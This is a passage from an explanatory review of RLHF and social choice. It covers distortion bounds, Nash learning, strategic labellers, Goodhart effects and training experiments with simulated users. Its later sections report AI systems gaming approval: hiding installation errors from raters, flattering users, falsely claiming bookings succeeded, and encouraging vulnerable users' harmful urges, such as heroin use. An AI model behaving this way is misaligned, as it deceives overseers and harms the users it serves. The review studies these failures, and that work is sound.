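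$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Collecting more comparisons from new people doesn't help. To see why, take $\beta = 5$ and suppose that just under 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The small group nearly always picks the special answer, and the large group rejects it only 62 per cent of the time, so every comparison comes out exactly even. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others. But the data would look identical if a different answer were the special one. A method can only guess, and if there are many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

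The loss comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steepest where two utilities are equal and flattens as they move apart. At $\beta = 5$, a utility gap of 0.1 moves a person's choice probability 12 points away from even, and a gap of 1 moves it 49 points. The weak preference therefore counts about two and a half times as much per unit of utility as the strong one. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever choice probabilities are not linear in utility gaps, even with only two answers.

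Gölz and colleagues suppose, for example, that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1 per cent of the time. This implies a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a bound of about 2.34, so the best method guarantees at least about 43 per cent of the achievable average. They reasonably call this tolerable for a worst case. At $\beta = 50$ the bound is 25, and the guarantee falls to 4 per cent.

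### A method that reaches the bound

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't give each answer a score. It trains towards the equilibrium of a game between two models, in which a model earns points when people prefer its answer to its opponent's. At equilibrium, no permitted rival beats the model on average. The method also handles cycles in majority preference, which can arise even when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With no limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point, Nash learning gives each of these answers a third of the time.

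Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the lower bound exactly, and the main step is short. Write $\pi$ for the Nash model and $\pi^*$ for the permitted model with the highest average utility. Since no rival beats $\pi$, it wins at least half its comparisons against $\pi^*$. Let $L = 1/4$ be the slope of the basic S-shaped curve at its steepest point, and $\ell_\beta$ its average slope over the range that utility gaps can cover. The curve's shape then gives

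$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(L \cdot \mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi) - \ell_\beta \cdot \mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi^*)\right).$$

Rearranging shows that $\pi^*$ is at most $L/\ell_\beta$ times as good as $\pi$, and this ratio equals the lower bound. The guarantee holds for any starting model and any choice of which answers people compare. But it is only a worst-case guarantee, and with the sixty and the forty at $\beta = 50$, Nash learning picks A, as the ballot does.

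### Why RLHF resembles a Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed a voting rule that rewards options for ranking high on many ballots. In pairwise comparisons, an answer's Borda score is the probability that it beats an answer drawn at random from the comparison data. RLHF without the drift penalty chooses the answer with the highest Borda score, although nobody designed it to.

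The reason lies in how developers fit the preference model. Write $r(y)$ for the score of answer $y$, $\mu(z)$ for the frequency of answer $z$ in the comparison data, and $\sigma$ for the Bradley-Terry curve. The scores fit best when every answer's predicted overall win rate equals its actual one:

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score gets a higher fitted score. Without a drift penalty, training then puts all the model's probability on the top-scoring answer.

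A Borda count favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. It is also sensitive to which other answers are in the data. Suppose that nobody among the sixty and the forty wavers, and that the data also include a paraphrase of B that everyone finds very slightly worse than B. A beats each of the other two 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats its own paraphrase, for an average of 70 per cent, so B now wins. That happens to be the better result here, but nobody's view of A or B has changed. Language models produce paraphrases very easily, so Halpern and colleagues treat this as a practical problem. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates.

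The match with Borda also assumes that the preference model can set each answer's score independently. A real network scores all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can lead a simple linear preference model to score one answer below another when every labeller prefers the first.

Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable bound and, for large $\beta$, at least about twice the bound. At $\beta = 4.6$, the upper limit is about 5.5. The same results apply to public chatbot leaderboards that fit one Bradley-Terry score per model to users' votes.

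### When the drift penalty makes things worse

With the drift penalty restored, RLHF can do far worse than this. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, here called the favourite, the runner-up and the niche answer. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 97 per cent of people value the favourite at 1, the runner-up at 0.2 and the niche answer at 0. The other 3 per cent value only the niche answer, at 1. The runner-up's average utility is then 0.194, and the niche answer's is 0.03.

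Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve the favourite. The niche answer beats it 3.6 per cent of the time, thanks to its few devotees, and the runner-up beats it only 3.2 per cent of the time, so the preference model scores the niche answer above the runner-up. That ranking would do no harm if the chatbot could learn to give the favourite, but suppose the starting model almost never writes the favourite and the penalty keeps the trained model from doing so. Of the other two answers, the chatbot then learns to give the niche one, which delivers less than a sixth of the achievable average utility.

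The gap grows exponentially with $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, if the runner-up is worth 0.1 to the majority and two people in ten thousand are devoted to the niche answer, the same construction loses a factor of about 500. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the answers the model can give with each other. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

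Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. They analyse a version with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before training the language model on them. They find that the loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the starting model tends to write. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If those frequencies differ by at most a factor of a thousand, $B$ is only about 7. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

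This answers most of the objection. The case with the favourite depends on people comparing answers that the starting model hardly ever writes, and a developer can avoid that by having labellers compare the starting model's own answers. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers is riskier. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that such a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. RLHF's guarantee still isn't quite as good as Nash learning's, since Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the two grow at the same rate but that nobody has shown the exact factors to be equal. Both methods are also limited by what single comparisons can reveal.

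### Getting more information from each person

One way around that limit is to ask the same person the same question several times, which shows whose answers change. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeats needed to rank options correctly by average utility grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. In simulations, one of their methods, which varies the number of repeats at random, averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per case.

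The proof assumes that each person's repeated answers are independent. But people remember their last answer and may repeat it to be consistent, in which case asking again adds no information. Repeats also help less when people are nearly certain. At $\beta = 50$, for example, each of the sixty would pick B only about once in 150 tries. Other evidence of intensity may be more practical, such as the time a labeller takes to decide, which Halpern and colleagues mention.

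Unlike an election, a chatbot can also give different people different answers. If it could tell the sixty from the forty, it could give A to the sixty and B to the forty, for an average utility of 0.73. Brodkey and colleagues tested this idea on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, giving each method one simulated choice per person. They measured how far each of six overlapping groups fell short of its best fixed mix of coffees, as a ratio where higher is worse. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population and 1.08 when the method took group membership into account. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so optimising for everyone together left some groups worse off than random serving did.

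The simulated choices always followed the ratings. The theory guarantees nothing in that case, yet the losses were small, which is some evidence that worst cases are rare. But the experiment required every method to stay fairly close to a random mix, which limited the losses any of them could cause.

### When people misreport

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

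Voters who misreport their preferences can lower average utility, as in the Borda count with the paraphrase. When everyone votes honestly, B wins because everyone ranks it above its own paraphrase. But if 21 of the sixty people who prefer A falsely say they prefer the paraphrase to B, B's average win rate falls from 70 per cent to just below A's 60 per cent, and A wins. Each of the sixty then gains 0.1 and each of the forty who prefer B loses 1, so average utility falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

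With only two options, an honest vote is always best under simple majority rule. But when a developer infers how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it, people with weak preferences can gain by hiding their hesitation. At $\beta = 5$, B wins because the sixty who prefer A sometimes choose B. If they understood how the developer would use their choices, they could pick A every time, and A's share of comparisons would rise from 38 to 60 per cent.

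*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. One existing method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and then maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare. Under this method, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, destroy nearly all of the achievable welfare. The labeller does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about, which gives them influence over the features people do care about.

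Ruling out such manipulation completely can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if labellers can never gain by misreporting their preferences under some version of RLHF, then in the worst case that version achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labellers. They prove this by converting the training method into a voting rule, which, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. The fixed labeller may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

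These results show what can happen, but not that labellers often lie. A paid labeller following written instructions has little reason to care how the chatbot turns out. People who give feedback on a product they use, or on answers about a political cause they support, have more reason to care, and a group of them could coordinate.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' estimated preferences on each feature instead of the average. If five labellers' weights on a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last labeller can raise the average from 3 to 102 by reporting 500, but the median stays at 3. Under further assumptions, their method leaves labellers little to gain from lying and approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But the median also ignores honest differences in how strongly people feel. If sixty of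 a hundred people prefer A by 0.1 and forty prefer B by 1, a median rule would choose A, although the average preference favours B.

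## Why strong optimisation of approval can reward manipulation

Approval can mismeasure welfare even with a single user who answers honestly, because people sometimes like things that do them no good. Optimisation makes such mistakes matter more, since a system that searches for whatever earns the most approval will also find the answers people overrate. The loss of welfare depends on the kind of error, and it can be especially large when the system can produce the errors itself.

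### Random errors

Suppose a developer draws $N$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. This is best-of-N sampling, and a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. Write an answer's approval as $A = W + E$, where $W$ is its effect on the user's welfare and $E$ is the error, with all three measured from their averages. In the mildest case $W$ and $E$ are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and they have equal variance. An answer whose approval is $p$ above the mean then has expected welfare

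$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid A = p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,p = \frac{p}{2}.$$

The half follows from symmetry. $W$ and $E$ behave identically and add up to $p$, so on average each accounts for half of it.

If $W$ and $E$ each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 10 answers has, on average, a score 2.2 above the mean and welfare 1.1 above the mean. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Stronger selection still helps the user, but welfare rises only half as much as the score.

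Researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule tells a developer how far to discount each score. (Discounting changes which answer wins only if some scores are noisier than others.)

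Approval becomes less informative among the best-liked answers. In the example, its correlation with welfare is 0.71 across all answers but only about 0.30 among the best-liked 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation falls to zero as the top group gets smaller, though extremely slowly.

### Heavy-tailed errors

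These results depend on very large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it tends to for financial losses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that strong selection can achieve nothing when errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose an answer's welfare is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the error in its approval is independent of its welfare, and a developer keeps only answers whose approval exceeds a threshold. The table gives the average welfare of the kept answers under three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with $P(E>x)=e^{-x}$, and a power law with $P(E>x)=1/x^3$ for $x$ above 1.

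| Approval threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

Under the power law, a threshold of 2 keeps about half of all answers, and nearly all of those kept are good. Raising the threshold to 100 keeps only about one in a million. To pass it, a good answer needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101, which is 94 per cent as likely. Approval at that level reflects almost entirely luck, so the user gets an average answer.

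The theorem assumes that the error is independent of welfare and that welfare has a sufficiently thinner tail than the error. If a few answers are enormously beneficial, extreme approval may well indicate one of them. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If approval and welfare have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent.

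The drift penalty in RLHF doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the errors again follow a power law, and training raises the probability of answers scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The average score goes up by about 15, but average welfare hardly changes, and the drift term goes up by only 0.02 because the model's behaviour is unchanged 99.9 per cent of the time. With exponential errors, raising that probability to one in a thousand would increase both the average score and the drift term by about 10, so the penalty would work. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the score is heavy-tailed, a model could earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift, though they don't prove that training will find such a model. If welfare itself is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from the errors, such a model leaves users practically no better off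 than the starting model did.

Best-of-N sampling is less exposed to this problem because it can only pick from the $N$ answers it has drawn. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the best-of-N score grows no faster than a power of $\log N$ for a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open preference models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. A search for text with extremely high scores found little. Using the highest-scoring text it found 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a drift of about 13. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to have been the main problem in these models, which were small and date from 2023 or earlier.

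### Errors that depend on welfare

Quality can fall under strong optimisation even though scores look light-tailed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports such a fall and notes that independent normal noise cannot explain it, because with such noise higher approval always means higher welfare on average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of welfare.

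Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out what dependence does. If welfare has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the $p/2$ result for normal distributions becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid A = p] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,p.$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, this is $p/2$ again. But if $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, people overrate mainly the answers that are bad for them. The fraction is then $-0.25$, so each extra point of approval lowers the user's welfare by a quarter of a point, even without a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the least beneficial answers have the largest errors and strong selection drives welfare to its minimum.

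Errors can depend on welfare when the signal leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a feed whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose to optimise revenue and engagement quality.

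Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and community well-being.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the designers do well, because revenue and engagement quality are scarce and giving up a little diversity yields a lot more of both. Beyond the second row, every further gain in the measured total makes things worse. The optimiser continues past that point because, as long as any diversity is left, it can raise the measured total by giving some up and using the freed attention.

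Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this ends badly for every proxy that omits something, whichever attributes it measures. They assume that more of each attribute is better, that all attributes compete for a limited resource, and that pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually becomes impossible or not worth it. They also assume that the neglected attributes can fall far enough to do serious harm, and that the optimiser keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get. The last two assumptions are the easiest to doubt. A recipe app that ignores its users' taste in music can't do much damage to it, and an optimiser of limited ability may never get past the second row of the table. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law: a flawed proxy can still improve matters if the optimiser's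 capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

In the same model, a possible remedy is for designers to keep updating the proxy to cover whatever is currently most valuable per unit of resource. Each small step can then improve the true total, provided the designers can tell what that is and the system does not change the world faster than they can react.

### Help and flattery

So far the system has exploited existing errors, but a chatbot can also create them. Suppose it has ten units of effort to spend on a user. A unit of real help adds 0.1 to both approval and welfare. A unit of flattery adds 0.3 to approval and subtracts 0.2 from welfare.

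| Effort | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of help | +1 | +1 |
| 5 of each | +2 | −0.5 |
| 10 units of flattery | +3 | −2 |

A chatbot that maximises approval puts all its effort into flattery. This raises approval by 3 and lowers the user's welfare by 2, although the same effort put into help could have raised welfare by 1. Diminishing returns reduce the harm, but the user still ends up worse off. If each effect grows with the square root of the effort, approval is highest when the chatbot puts nine units of effort into flattery for every one it puts into help.

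Adding a direct measure of welfare to the reward helps only if that measure has enough weight. Here, flattery remains the better strategy as long as approval makes up more than 60 per cent of the reward.

Wang and Huang (2026) generalise this reasoning in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang prove that an AI system with limited effort will likewise put too little of it into qualities that its evaluation doesn't measure. They call this inevitable, but their proof doesn't establish how large the shortfall is, and a small one might not matter. In their account of sycophancy, labellers struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, so the reward gives too much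 weight to pleasing people.

Even a modest reward for agreement can have a large effect. In idealised RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ the weight on the drift penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. After training, it agrees 40 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$ and 93 per cent with $\beta=0.25$. If corrections scored one point higher instead, training with $\beta=1$ would cut agreement to 8 per cent.

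Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had publicly available preference models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling chose more sycophantic answers to those questions and less sycophantic answers to the rest. Optimising approval therefore strengthens whichever tendency the labellers' choices already reward, whether that is flattery or correction.

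### Raters who see only part of the work

People often rate work they have not fully seen. For example, a user of a coding assistant may read only a short summary of several hours of activity. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates accordingly. RLHF then trains the system to do what looks best to the rater.

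One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time and is then worth 6 to the user. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden error makes the failure harder to fix. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a one in four chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values an empty log at −1.5. If the assistant leaves errors visible, its average rating and its average value to the user are both 1. If it hides them, its average rating is 2.25 but its average value to the user is 0, so training on ratings favours hiding errors. The incentive disappears only if the rater, seeing an empty log, thinks the chance of a hidden failure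 is more than two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system makes people overestimate its work more than the truly best system would, and so it looks better. When raters are too suspicious, the opposite fault appears, *overjustification*, where the system gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest could have been used for planning. Similarly, an assistant might produce long logs that nobody wants to read, because the rater would take a short one as a sign of idleness.

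They prove that if the system that looks best is not the one that is best, it must show at least one of these faults. The argument is short. For any system,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{real value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation},$$

with each term averaged over everything the system does. Compared with the truly best system, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower real value, so the left-hand side is larger. Either overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification. The proof requires that the same events always look the same to the rater.

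This argument requires the rater to be wrong about how the system behaves, but it doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone. A rational rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors would discount logs that show no errors by the right amount, so apparent and real value would agree on average. Few raters are in that position. A developer could instead model what raters believe and correct for it. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulated tests, but it can fail even when the developer knows the raters' beliefs exactly. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so users' ratings can't show how much they mind the hiding, no matter how many are collected.

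### Systems that change what people want

A system might also change the standards by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose preferences, beliefs and moods determine how they score each of the system's actions. Those actions can also change the person's preferences, beliefs and moods. In the main example, Bob would initially score being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0 and lets him return to his old self.

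A feed that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen scores each moment by his *current* preferences. Converting him loses 100 on the first step, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third, so over three or more steps the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep him converted, even though his original self would have objected.

Judging every step by Bob's *final* preferences is worse. This rewards converting him even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves of having been shown the material. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF for chatbots resembles this, since labellers judge an answer after it has affected them.

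Going by Bob's *initial* preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, because the system then gains nothing by winning over a later Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he loses interest. Serving initial preferences can also mean changing someone for the worse. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't pursue it. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his old self would have wanted it to.

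Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a serious fault in each. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person that could result would judge its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. That rules out converting Bob, but it would also rule out a good deal of teaching and therapy. The difficulty is partly that Bob's scores could also describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves every later one, and most people would think the teacher had done that child a favour. The difference between the two cases must lie in whether the change was legitimate, which approval data does not record.

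### When the incentive is weak or absent

A system has less incentive to change people when its reward covers only a short period. If changing a user lowers approval by 5 points at the start and then adds 0.1 points on each later visit, the change increases total approval only after more than 50 of those visits. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple model in which a user's preferences can change once and cannot change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, the change always increases total reward over a long enough period.

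However, short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose a misleading headline gains one extra click today but loses half a click on each of the next ten visits, because the reader trusts the site less. The net loss is four clicks, so a system that counts all eleven visits will avoid the headline, but one that counts only today's clicks will use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

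A system has no incentive to manipulate people if nothing it does to them can affect its reward. For example, a program rewarded only when a computer verifies its proofs gains nothing by flattering a reader. Standard RLHF does not meet this condition. A preference model does the scoring in its last step, but that model learned from the choices of people who were open to flattery. Shapira and colleagues identify another safe case, in which the starting model practically never agrees with false beliefs, so training has almost nothing to amplify.

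Finally, manipulation has to raise approval more than honest help does. Suppose a unit of flattery adds 0.3 to approval when the user doesn't notice it and subtracts 0.3 when they do. Once users notice more than a third of the time, a unit of flattery adds less on average than the 0.1 that a unit of help adds, and the approval-maximising chatbot puts all ten units into help. A small change in how alert users are can switch the chatbot from all flattery to all help, or back. If the chatbot learns to flatter more subtly, flattery can again raise approval more than help does. A chatbot that can tell its users apart may flatter only those who don't notice, as happened in some training runs with simulated users.

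## Training experiments with simulated users and voters

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by training models on approval from simulated people and tracking quality or harm with a separate measure not used in training. Simulated people cost less than real participants, and nobody is hurt when a model learns to give them dangerous advice.

### When a model stands in for the labellers

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2022, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" preference model trained on the human comparisons collected for InstructGPT. They trained much smaller preference models to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then optimised a language model against one of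 the small models and measured how the gold model's score for its answers changed.

The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the drift from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the preference model and the method. This $\beta$ is not the drift penalty or the temperature. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the drift is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

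Larger preference models and more comparisons raised the peak, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same drift. The drift penalty raised the small model's score at any given drift without improving the gold score, so it did no more than stopping the training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

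Later work has found the same rise and fall in some newer methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that developers can reduce the decline by combining several preference models or by marking down uncertain scores.

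These experiments test only part of the argument against optimising approval, because the gold model is a model of what labellers like. The falling gold score shows that strong optimisation against an imperfect copy of people's taste can produce answers that displease them, but not whether answers that please them are good for them. If labellers enjoy flattery, a flattering answer gets a high gold score, and combining several preference models won't help if they have all learned to reward flattery.

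### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings in four settings. User ratings can't measure harm when the users themselves reward harmful answers, so the researchers had another model check the answers for harm.

In *therapy talk*, a user tempted by something like drink, theft or violence asks for support, and approves if the chatbot validates the temptation. In *booking assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the tool always returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentions the error. In *action advice*, a user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication after a transplant. Users who go ahead enjoy it, which can raise their later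 ratings. In *political questions*, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that hint at their own.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having earned a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having earned a thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the disapproved ones less likely, without needing paired comparisons. They repeated this with fresh conversations until ratings stopped rising.

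| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 | To encourage harmful urges |
| Booking assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 | To claim false successes or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot showed almost no problematic behaviour. The exceptions were some of its advice on what users should do and a tendency to agree with them about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. One trained chatbot told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. Another said it had booked a couple's anniversary dinner, although the restaurant's system was down. In follow-up runs on therapy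 talk, the share of harmful answers to users who rewarded them reached 100 per cent in the worst scenarios.

The booking chatbot learned to hide errors, as the theory predicts for raters who see only part of the work. Some learned behaviour also carried over to new settings. The chatbot trained only on action advice lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68. Harm increased similarly in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

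### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Not everyone who seeks support wants encouragement to steal or drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for validating their harmful urges, and the others rewarded it for advice that helped them resist. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

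Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else appropriately. The average ratings show why training led to this behaviour.

| Therapy chatbot | Rating from vulnerable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only vulnerable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

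A chatbot that encouraged every user's worst urges would score very poorly in a population where 98 per cent of people dislike it. One that can tell its users apart scores higher with both vulnerable users and everyone else. In a population with 2 per cent vulnerable users, these figures imply that the overall average rises only from about 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from the other users, so the developer would see little cause for alarm.

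*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the experiments, reports that vulnerable users received almost as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. It suggests that the number of vulnerable users in the data matters rather than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text mentions the city. If this is right, large services are more exposed to the problem than small ones, since 2 per cent of ten million users is 200,000 people.

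The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users whose profiles did not mention gullibility. In further experiments, half the users were vulnerable. In one, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than before. It had more trouble when there was no profile and users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so it had to rely on their replies. In that case, it gave harmful answers to 75 per cent of vulnerable users and, by mistake, to 20 per cent of the others.

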